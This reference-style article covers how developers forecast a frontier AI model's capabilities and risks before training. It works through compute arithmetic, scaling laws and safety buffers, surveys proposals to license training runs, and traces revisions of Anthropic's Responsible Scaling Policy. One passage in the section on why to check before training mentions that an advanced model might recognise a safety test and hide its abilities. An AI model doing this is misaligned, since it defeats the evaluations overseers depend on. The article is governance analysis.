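# Requirements to forecast a frontier AI model's capabilities and risks before training it

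## What it means to forecast a model before training it

A pre-training forecast is a developer's estimate, made before training an AI model, of what the model will be able to do or what risks it will pose. Such forecasts concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. Most rules for frontier models take effect near release, when the developer can test the finished model. A smaller number of laws, drafts and company policies call for a judgement before the training run, the computation that produces the model. The developer then has to record what it expects and decide whether the run should start, and under what conditions. A document that records this judgement is a training risk assessment.

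Nobody can test a model before it is trained. At that point, the developer has only a plan for the training run and what it has learned from older and smaller models.

### From plan to release

Before training a frontier model, the developer decides how large the model will be, how much data it will learn from, and how many computer chips it will use for how long. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a frontier run often needs tens of thousands of chips, so companies have a strong financial reason to get these numbers right in advance. Developers make the pre-training forecast at this stage, and they may also decide to delay the run. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, moved its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January.

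While planning a large model, developers train many smaller ones to learn which data and methods will work at full size. Some people in the industry call these trials "derisking runs". They use more computing than an outsider might guess. The research group Epoch AI found that the final training run accounts for a small share of research computing at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. It also put OpenAI's spending on research computing at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Trial runs supply much of the evidence for a forecast, but they also make the phrase "before training" ambiguous. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, dates the start of a model's lifecycle from the large pretraining run, which may follow smaller experimental ones, so a developer can spend heavily on experiments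 before that lifecycle officially starts.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of the run. The model processes billions or trillions of examples while the training algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer can commit to testing saved copies of the unfinished model at set points, such as after fixed amounts of computation. These tests measure a model that already exists, so they are not forecasts.

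Post-training turns the raw model into a useful one. Developers show it examples of good answers, reward it for outputs that are correct or that people prefer, and alternate this with testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model runs. A forecast that covers only pretraining therefore misses a growing part of what the finished model will do.

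Often the company next deploys the model internally, where its own staff use it, sometimes to build its successor. Outsiders know little about this stage. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) describes one check at this stage, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve future models. The model is then released to customers or the public, and monitoring follows. Most rules require tests just before release. Release is irreversible for an "open-weight" model, whose parameters anyone may download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, therefore recommends risk analysis before development as well as before and after deployment.

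### What a developer can calculate in advance

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a run uses, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer can estimate it from the plan alone. For a standard "dense" language model, the usual approximation is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model reads in training. The 6 comes from counting. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more while the training algorithm works out the correction. A model with 10¹² parameters and 2 × 10¹³ training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. For those, N counts the active fraction.)

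Developers can also calculate the same total from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the run achieves. The European Commission's worked example for Nvidia's H100 chip assumes a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, of which the run achieves half. At that rate, 100,000 chips would complete the run above in about 28 days. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. For the most capable models, it also expects developers to count post-training and the generation of private synthetic data, but to leave out failed experiments.

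Compute helps with forecasting because of scaling laws. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) defines these as the predictable relationship between the inputs to a model (compute, data and parameters) and its resulting performance. Performance here usually means loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. A common form is

L = E + aC⁻ᵇ

where E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to small runs. If b were 0.05, a tenfold increase in compute would cut the part of the loss above the floor by about 11%. The developer draws the curve through its trial runs and reads off the value for the planned one.

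Loss, however, is only indirectly related to risk. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. The link between loss and capabilities gives forecasters the most trouble. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) notes that loss declines smoothly while an ability can appear abruptly. Some of this abruptness may come from how the ability is measured. A mathematics test that accepts only exact answers can show a sudden jump where a test that gives partial credit would show gradual improvement. But a developer who wants to know whether a model can break into a network cares about whether the whole attack succeeds.

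Raw compute also leaves out progress in methods. Effective compute includes it by measuring how much compute an older method would have needed to reach the same performance. If a developer's algorithms are three times as efficient as those behind an earlier model, the run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 3.6 × 10²⁶ relative to that model. The figure depends on how performance is measured, such as by loss or by a test score. Heim and Koessler stress that a developer can measure effective compute only after training, so before training it must itself be forecast. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contrasts an earlier estimate that efficiency grows by a factor of 2.83 a year with evidence that the gain depends strongly on the scale of the run. A correction factor that holds for small trial models may therefore be wrong for the large one.

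A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards or stop, such as the ability to give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. A compute threshold is only an amount of computation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) advises against using compute thresholds as a direct input to high-stakes decisions, because compute is a very imperfect proxy for risk.

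A safety buffer is the margin between the level that triggers a warning and the level at which a model would be dangerous. Tse and colleagues use "yellow lines" to give early warning of "red lines", the outcomes they consider unacceptable. Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of about ten times in compute, to allow for future improvements in post-training. If a developer expected danger at 10²⁷ FLOP, that buffer would put the warning at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the example run would trigger it.

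### Notice, forecast, preparation and permission

Discussions of checks before training often run together four different demands. The example run helps to separate them.

An authority may only want notice that a training run is coming. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. According to the Commission's guidelines, notice may be due before training is complete, since developers allocate compute in advance. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, also covered both planned and current development of models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer of the example run could satisfy either rule using the 6ND arithmetic, without predicting the model's capabilities.

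A requirement to forecast is harder to meet, because the developer must commit to a prediction about the model's abilities, such as how likely it is to cross a threshold for cyberattacks. Tse and colleagues want open-weight developers to estimate, before development, how much more dangerous a model would be if someone removed its safeguards. The developer can keep this kind of forecast private and need not act on it.

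Preparation means having safeguards ready for the model the developer expects. If the developer forecasts an ability that spies or criminals would want, it needs strong security before the parameters exist, because otherwise the model is exposed while security is being improved. Developers can be asked to prepare without a detailed forecast. Heim and Koessler propose tying some precautions, such as cybersecurity, to planned compute, and letting developers drop them later if tests show they were unnecessary.

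If a developer needs permission to train a model, someone else can refuse. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who submit to oversight would have authority to train potentially risky frontier systems, and proposals for licences rest on the same principle. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for blocking the training of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

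The requirements differ in how far they can delay or prevent a training run. A developer that only has to give notice and write a forecast can start on schedule whatever the forecast contains. A duty to prepare can delay the run if the safeguards are not ready in time. Under a permit requirement, the authority can stop the run altogether, but it must judge a forecast it did not make, usually with less knowledge of the methods than the developer has.

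### The proposal of 2023

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) contains the first detailed statement of the idea. It came out in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and was written by 21 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and policy institutes. Most of the paper concerns how to test models for dangerous abilities and for a tendency to use them. The part on "responsible training" takes up less than a page but sets out a full procedure.

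The developer first tests weaker models, including those from earlier runs and experimental ones trained in preparation for the new run. It uses the results to try to forecast how the planned model would do on the same tests, looking in particular for areas where greater scale makes behaviour worse. The forecast feeds into a training risk assessment, and the developer delays the run if the results are worrying enough. It can use the time to study why the problem arose, or change the architecture, the data or the training tasks. Shevlane and colleagues warned that such changes should address the cause and not merely improve the test scores. If the developer still doubts it can train a safe model at the planned size, it can train a smaller one. It continues testing at regular intervals during training and can pause the run if the results are bad.

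In a footnote, Shevlane and colleagues advised developers not to assume that a run will stay on schedule, to have other useful work ready for idle chips, and to avoid firm promises to customers or investors about release dates. They also suggested that developers report extracts from training risk assessments to outsiders. They thought that in "mature governance regimes" a potentially risky run could require approval from an external auditor or a regulator.

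The main weakness, which the paper acknowledged, is that some abilities appear only at greater scale, which makes forecasting from small models much harder. Other abilities get worse with scale before they get better. Abilities can also go unnoticed in existing models. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its results. The paper also did not specify the central threshold, which is how bad the predicted outcome must be, and how certain, before a developer should hold back.

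### Why check before training at all

One reason to forecast a model's risks before training it is that a dangerous model can do harm without ever going on sale, because someone may steal it or release it by accident. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay by David Janků of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, cites the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model. Janků adds that a sufficiently advanced model might recognise a safety test and hide what it can do, in which case testing the finished model would be falsely reassuring.

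Internal deployment is another reason to forecast before training. A company that tests only before public release may by then have used the model for weeks on its own code and research. Shevlane and colleagues suggested in 2023 that highly capable models might need testing before internal use, with coding assistants for AI researchers as their main example. Cancelling a model is also easier before the training run, when most of the money is unspent, than afterward, when the developer would have to write off hundreds of millions of dollars while competitors release their models. Finally, some protections work best if the developer builds them in from the start. Tse and colleagues report that models pretrained on data without hazardous material resist later tampering far better than models that developers patch after training.

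The main objection to forecasting a model before training it is that the model does not exist yet and so cannot be tested. Heim and Koessler judged in 2024 that capability forecasts were probably still highly unreliable, citing wide disagreement among forecasters. A forecast that overstates the risk delays a harmless and perhaps useful model, while one that understates it may weaken the case for careful testing later.

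Heim and Koessler propose matching the consequence to the quality of the measure. A crude estimate can justify notification, closer scrutiny and precautions that a developer may later remove, while costly and final requirements should wait for tests of the model itself. Janků goes further, arguing that states should define which systems are too risky to develop and require guarantees of safety before development begins. Janků's essay does not explain how a developer could give such a guarantee for a model that nobody has trained, or how a state could verify it.

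## Proposals to license training runs

A training licence is a permit that a developer must get from a public authority before starting a training run. Researchers, two US senators and several advocacy groups proposed versions of this between 2023 and 2025. Some versions would require the developer to predict the model's capabilities. Others would grant the licence based on the developer's security and working practices, and would use compute only to decide who has to apply.

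### How a training licence would work

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by 24 contributors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, sets out the general case for licensing. It treats licensing as the strictest of several options, justified only for the riskiest models and only where weaker rules look inadequate. A fine comes after the fact, whereas a licence lets a regulator act before a developer releases a model widely, or before it builds one. One reason the paper gives for the earlier check is that a company may never release its model, and may instead use it to produce inventions to sell.

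Most proposals follow similar steps. The developer calculates from its plan how much compute the run will use. If the total exceeds a legal threshold, the developer applies for a licence and describes the run, its security and how it will test the model during training. A regulator, sometimes advised by outside auditors, refuses the licence or grants it with or without conditions. If the licence is granted, the developer starts training, tests unfinished copies of the model and reports anything unexpected. The run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP described earlier would exceed every numerical threshold in the licensing proposals.

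Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a development licence could require the developer to protect its models from theft, keep registers of risks and incidents, and assess the risks before each new run. They put forecasting from small trial models in a separate list of practices for the future. A developer could respond to a worrying forecast by scheduling extra tests, or by starting the run only after meeting safety and security milestones. It would also avoid using many times more compute than was used to train the largest model already known to be safe.

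They had reason to be cautious about forecasting. In an appendix, they wrote that no rigorous method existed for determining before training whether a planned model would have dangerous abilities. Still, in a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 94% agreed that leading labs should assess risks before training, and 98% agreed that they should do so before release.

Supporters of licensing point to other industries that need the state's permission in advance. Anderljung and colleagues compare a licence to release a model with the approval a drug needs before sale. They found fewer parallels for licensing development, and named two from the United States. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before testing and then flies under restrictions. People who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules, pass security checks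 and accept inspections. In both cases the authority mainly restricts how people handle a hazard it already understands, whereas with a planned model it does not yet know whether there is a hazard or what kind it would be.

### Licences based on security and working practices

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for an AI law, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (archived by AGORA, 2023). It would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models used for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants. The framework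 has no compute threshold and does not require companies to predict anything before training, so a company with the required programmes in place could apparently start any training run.

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024), by a policy analyst at the research organisation RAND, suggested a separate licence for each of three stages. In its example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where frontier models are trained. OpenAI would need a second licence to train a model in one of them, and a third to offer the finished model to customers. The training licence would require OpenAI to use secure facilities and hardware, control access to the model's parameters, guard against insider threats and test the model at regular intervals during training. OpenAI could meet these conditions without forecasting the model's capabilities. Smith also described a lighter variant,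 in which a developer would need a licence only for deployment but could not get one if it had trained the model carelessly.

The advocacy group ControlAI proposed a stricter regulator in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. A developer would need a licence for any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP and would have to submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that proves too dangerous. An expert board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown. Developers who build applications on a licensed model would also need a licence.

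ControlAI would require a licence for data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. About 100 H100 chips reach that threshold at peak speed, and they would need more than three years at that speed to perform 10²⁵ operations. ControlAI presumably set the threshold this low so that nobody could split a large run across small, unlicensed sites.

ControlAI's proposed training licence does not mention a forecast. ControlAI would also prohibit some kinds of AI outright, including systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks and systems that improve other AI systems. Another prohibition is garbled in the published text, but it seems meant to forbid developing a system unless the developer can make a robust safety case about its "capabilities of concern". A developer could hardly make that case before training without predicting those capabilities.

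### Licences that depend on a forecast

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge described a gradual route to licensing in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Developers would first notify the government of planned frontier runs. Later they would have to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence of the model's expected capabilities and risks, details of security and a plan for testing. Independent assessors could comment on the argument or carry out the assessment themselves. Eventually, regulators might have to approve each run, and would refuse if they were not satisfied that the risk was low enough.

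Belfield bases the proposal on the safety cases that operators submit when they build and run nuclear power plants, and on the approvals required for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. An AI developer would have weaker evidence than a nuclear operator, who can base a safety case on the plant's design and the behaviour of its materials. The developer has a training plan and some results from smaller models. Belfield argues that the extra work would be modest, because companies already plan and check such expensive runs internally.

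In *AI Regulation*, Shahar Avin, a contributor to *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed a flow chart in which the forecast determines whether a developer needs a licence. The developer estimates the risk from the model's expected capabilities, using categories set by a national regulator. If the risk is low, the scheme no longer applies and the developer follows whatever other rules exist. If it is high, the developer needs permission from the regulator or from a recognised peer review. Training a model of very high risk would be a serious crime. A developer with permission assesses the risks internally before training, has an auditor review the assessment and reports to the regulator. It then trains a minimal version, submits it to outside testers and scales up in steps, stopping to report any unexpected risks. Because a low forecast would exempt a developer from all these checks, developers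 would have a motive to underestimate the risk.

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, went furthest in making a forecast part of a licence. Its draft Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of April 2024 would create a federal agency to regulate hardware, training, model weights (the parameters) and deployment, with a separate permit for each. *RTFB*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, is a clause-by-clause review of the draft.

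The Center sorted AI systems into tiers. A system trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP would initially face no restrictions. Above that, the developer would register a training plan that names the maximum compute, the location, the system's purpose and its final scores on chosen benchmarks. A developer could only forecast these scores before training, and Mowshowitz found it odd to ask for them then. The developer would then test the system every month, and would have to stop training and report if the system reached 80% on any of certain benchmarks.

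Permits would start one tier higher, for systems that have a capability posing major security risks or that are at or very near the frontier. The agency would score each application for a training permit, giving credit for specifying the system's maximum intended capabilities, explaining why that level is safe, and having a theory that predicts how the capabilities will develop. It would also consider whether the applicant had shown in the past that it could forecast capabilities. The applicant would need a plan for responding to results that depart from the prediction, with measures up to halting training completely and reporting to the government.

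That last requirement makes the forecast useful even if it is wrong. If test results differ from what the developer predicted in writing, they show that it understands the model less well than it thought, and it has already agreed to act on this. The scoring is a weakness, however. Mowshowitz noted that the draft did not set the number of points an applicant needs, so a developer could acquire expensive hardware and still not know what would earn it a permit. It is also unclear whether an application that scored well on security would be rejected for a poor forecast.

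| Proposal | What triggers the duty | Capability forecast before the run | Who decides | If the run goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Perhaps 10²⁶ FLOP | Recommended, but not a stated licence condition | A regulator | The regulator can revoke the licence |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | A sophisticated general-purpose model or a high-risk use | No | Independent oversight body | Incident reports and audits |
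| Smith | Frontier development, with no figure given | No | Commerce, Energy or a new agency | Regular tests during training |
| ControlAI | 10²⁵ FLOP | Not stated | Independent agency | An expert board can order a shutdown |
| Belfield | A compute threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 | Yes | Regulator, with outside assessors | Authorities halt runs that break the rules |
| Avin | The forecast itself | Yes | Regulator or peer review | The developer stops and reports |
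| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | A dangerous capability, or closeness to the frontier | Yes, as part of a score | New federal agency | The developer follows its plan, up to a full halt |

### The problem of scope

If nobody can tell in advance which models will be dangerous, a licensing law has to cover many harmless ones. The Center for AI Policy conceded this while defending an earlier version of its plan online. Critics pointed out that the plan's definition of frontier AI, which included a threshold for training data, would cover models built on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. One critic counted 3,276 such models on a single website. The Center replied that the definition set out which models the agency would have authority over, and that it had to include some safe ones because exact capabilities are hard to predict before training. It dropped the data threshold, promised a fast-track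 exemption and later adopted the tiers. In the 2024 draft, the fast-track form would be less than two pages long and would suit systems such as weather forecasting and fraud detection.

Anderljung and colleagues also expected any definition to cover too much, and wanted clear exemptions to compensate. They suggested exempting every model trained with less than about 10²⁶ FLOP, an amount of compute that would have cost about $100 million in 2023. They also considered exempting any model expected to perform worse than one already shown to be safe, which would shrink the regulated group as evidence accumulated. But a new model with a better algorithm or better data may be more dangerous than a safe one even if it uses less compute, and a regulator would need sensitive technical information to notice.

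Others cite the same uncertainty to argue for tighter limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that MIRI chose these thresholds because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* argues that the unpredictability of future abilities is itself a reason to make risk management compulsory.

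This argument gives good reason to secure every large training run when nobody can tell which will produce a dangerous model, but it helps a regulator much less in deciding which runs to refuse. To reject one application and accept another, the regulator would need some basis for expecting the first model to be more dangerous, and nobody could forecast that reliably in 2023. A licence based on security avoids this problem because an inspector can check locks and access controls when the developer applies.

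### Expertise, discretion and incumbents

Smith acknowledged that the federal government lacks machine learning experts, who work mostly in industry and universities. He considered assigning licensing to the Department of Commerce, which had experience with export controls on chips, to the Department of Energy, which had national laboratories and supercomputers, or to a new agency that could concentrate on AI alone. Any of them would need its own technical staff and computing and, above all, the ability to act quickly. Anderljung and colleagues warned that a regulator that knows less than the companies may end up serving them. The proposed remedies include independent experts, staff rotation and a waiting period before former officials can work for a company they regulated.

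The hiring rules in the Center for AI Policy's draft can work against each other. The draft would let its agency hire quickly and pay 150% of the normal government salary in many posts, but it would exclude from senior posts anyone who had worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years or who owned related shares. Mowshowitz worried that this exclusion was too harsh. It would shut out many of the people best able to judge whether a developer's forecast was plausible, since few others have made one for a frontier model.

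Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the draft an unconstitutional "system of prior restraint", the legal term for a government blocking speech in advance. Mowshowitz thought Cato said this about too many bills for the charge to be a useful guide, but shared some of the unease. The agency would have discretion to weigh an applicant's reputation and resources, which it could use to favour insiders or punish a company the administration disliked. With fixed rules, though, a company could satisfy the wording and ignore the purpose. Mowshowitz would still have turned more of the scored criteria into firm requirements, so that a developer would at least know beforehand what it had to do.

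The draft's credit for past forecasting also favours established companies. A developer that has already trained several large models can show how its earlier predictions turned out and fit its curves to its own results, which a newcomer cannot do. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold licences, and proposed subsidies to help smaller ones comply. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024, a bill in the U.S. Congress, declares that new requirements should not bar new entrants, but this declaration does not lower their costs.

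Belfield replies more persuasively that the cost of training already keeps newcomers out. Only five to ten companies matter for this kind of regulation, each does a frontier run once or twice a year, and compliance would be a small part of the cost. This argument holds for a threshold near the frontier, but it is much less convincing for the registration duty at 10²⁴ FLOP. By the 2023 estimate above, a run of that size costs about $1 million, which a small company can afford, and the price has been falling.

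### Compute as the trigger

Compute is a weak measure of danger, and this matters more in licensing than in notification because a mistake can stop a training run. The main example in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) is OpenAI's o1-mini. It is a much smaller version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and OpenAI released both in September 2024. o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its strength came from post-training and from computing power used while answering. If a licence were required only above 10²⁶ FLOP, OpenAI could have trained o1-mini without applying for one.

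Ball and Ramakrishnan add that training compute is becoming harder to define. People once assumed that pretraining used about 99% of it, but by 2025 industry observers put post-training's share at 10% to 20%. The European Commission's guidelines already cover synthetic data and failed experiments, but leave open how to treat a small model whose design came from a large, licensed one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to become a practical question as AI automates more AI research.

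Supporters of thresholds reply that a developer can calculate compute before a run starts and that a regulator can adjust the number. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a formula that lowers the threshold as algorithms improve, much as laws index sums of money to inflation. The Center for AI Policy's draft would have the agency review its thresholds every year. Adjustment helps with steady gains in efficiency, but not much with a new method like o1's, which changes how capable a model can be for a given amount of compute and which the regulator sees only afterward. Belfield acknowledged that the case for the scheme would be much weaker if scaling stopped driving progress.

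Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead, with annual spending on AI research or computing as the possible trigger. They take no position on licensing. But Anderljung and colleagues had already noted that a state could license either the activity or the company, and it could require a licensed company to file a forecast for each important run, whatever its size. Such a requirement would have covered o1-mini. The regulator would still have to decide what to do with the forecast.

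### Developers abroad

A national licence does not bind developers in other countries, and it may encourage companies to move. Anderljung and colleagues suggested applying the rules to any model that people in the country can use, wherever the developer trained it. Companies that want customers there would then comply. This is a reasonable answer for commercial products, but it does not cover a foreign model that its developer keeps for internal use, which was one of the reasons for checking before training.

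Belfield's answer relies on hardware, because frontier developers need huge numbers of advanced chips and, at many steps of the supply chain, only one to three companies can make what is needed. Governments could let a company accumulate chips only if it accepts oversight. An international agency would inspect national regimes, and countries without an approved regime could not import the chips. Belfield expected this to take years or decades. MIRI's proposed agreement also depends on states accepting common limits. Until they do, a country that refuses to allow a training run risks someone training a similar model elsewhere, perhaps with worse security. This is a weaker argument against conditions such as protection from theft, because a developer's poor security helps rivals abroad.

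### What became of the proposals

No country has adopted any of these training licences. The 10²⁶ threshold that Anderljung and colleagues suggested reappeared in Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and since revoked, and in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Neither measure required developers to obtain a permit to train.

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he and Hawley introduced in 2025, would check models at a later point, requiring developers above a compute threshold to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal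 AI Risk Evaluation Act* welcomed the bill but noted a gap: unless companies must disclose what they are training and using internally, the government cannot be confident it knows what abilities they are creating.

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft had no congressional sponsors when it appeared, according to a Politico report quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. *Model Legislation* (2025), the Center's new version, would base permits on audits by independent private firms, which partly answers the objection that officials lack the knowledge to judge applications.

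Smith and Belfield made their proposals in papers for policymakers rather than in bills. Belfield proposed notification as the first step toward pre-approval, but the United States dropped its notification requirement when it revoked the executive order. ControlAI wanted to turn the US AI Safety Institute into an independent licensing agency. The government instead renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept it inside the Commerce Department.

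By 2026 American lawmakers were mostly working on tools other than licensing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, identifies an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, which are their written policies on severe risks. OpenAI has endorsed this approach. Its June 2026 blueprint, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) annotates, would write several state laws of this kind into federal law and then stop the states from making their own.

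The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would license auditors, whereas earlier proposals would have licensed developers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the government would license independent verification organisations, and each very large developer would have to retain one with access to its unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the responsible cabinet secretary, who could consider an emergency order. Developers would not need permission to begin a training run. Later that year, Amodei revived the idea that a government should be able to block a run by including it in Anthropic's proposals.

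## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023, while US senators were discussing licences for AI companies, Anthropic published the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its own conditions for training powerful models. The policy is a voluntary safety framework, so Anthropic sets the thresholds, judges whether its models have crossed them and can change the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

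Anthropic had issued nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* by July 2026. The first restricted training itself. The latest, version 3.4 (2026), mainly requires Anthropic to publish its reasoning about risk, and its promise to delay a training run depends on what competitors do.

| Version | Before training | During training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | No training of models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | Tests at set steps in effective compute or every three months, with a sixfold buffer | The same safeguards |
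| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | The same commitment | Tests at every fourfold step or after six months of post-training gains, with informal estimates of what comes next | A case that the model is far from the thresholds, or stronger safeguards |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Delay "as needed" in two scenarios that depend on competitors | A risk report every three to six months, and an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | A published analysis of any significantly more capable model |

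### Tests at every fourfold step

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) summarized the original policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm until the company had measures to keep the risk acceptable. If those measures fell behind, Anthropic would have to stop scaling up its models until they caught up. Anthropic grouped the measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against theft and misuse.

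To keep this promise, Anthropic had to notice when a model was approaching a dangerous level. It therefore tested its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computation, and every three months, to catch gains from post-training. The changelog in version 3.4 confirms that the original policy included the three-month interval and a "6× buffer". Its entry for version 2.0 gives the fourfold step but mentions a change only to the time limit, so the step apparently dates from 2023.

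Suppose that a model would become dangerous at an effective compute of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With a sixfold buffer, the tests should give a warning from 10²⁶ FLOP upward. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a copy of the model just below 10²⁶, gets no warning and continues training. The next test is due at four times that compute, about 4 × 10²⁶, which would take another 70 days to reach on the 100,000 chips of the earlier example. The model would then still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to become dangerous, so Anthropic would have room to stop. Without a buffer, a copy could pass just below 6 × 10²⁶, and the model could reach 2.4 × 10²⁷, four times the dangerous level, before the next test.

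The buffer only works if Anthropic can predict how a model's results will change when effective compute increases sixfold. If a dangerous ability appeared suddenly at three times the effective compute of the last test, the model would have it before the next test.

### From a buffer to informal estimates

In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions", so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but thought that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The review also disclosed other lapses, including that Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a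 model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step.

Version 2.0 dropped the fixed buffer and a rule about spending 1% of compute on drawing out a model's abilities. Testers now had to match the effort that a realistic attacker would make. They also had to give "informal estimates" of how further scaling and research would change a model's results on the same tasks. This is the closest the policy has come to a general duty to forecast. But the changelog mentions no required probability or date, without which an estimate is hard to check against the next model's results. It also mentions no predicted result that would make Anthropic pause.

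The time limit also doubled, to six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Anthropic explained that the three-month limit had pushed its teams to test often instead of testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. This is a fair reason, since a rushed test can miss an ability, but the longer limit made the loss of the buffer more serious. If post-training improvements multiply effective compute by 2.83 a year, the older estimate of algorithmic progress mentioned earlier, three months would add a factor of about 1.3 and six months about 1.7. A model that had also used up its fourfold step could then be 5.2 times beyond its last test under the old limit, which is within the old sixfold buffer, but 6.7 times beyond it under the new limit, which is not.

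Version 2.0 was stricter in one respect, because it required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold, where previously Anthropic had relied on tests specified in advance. Anthropic argued that fixed tests may miss new risks or give a warning long before the real danger. The required distance from a threshold remained a matter of judgement.

Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. Version 2.1 dropped Anthropic's commitment to design tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. Anthropic reasoned that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, but the company no longer had to work out in advance how it would recognise the next danger. Version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 safeguards must protect against. Under version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if a model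 needs ASL-3 safeguards that are not ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The company could therefore keep such a model if temporary measures were good enough.

### A promise that depends on competitors

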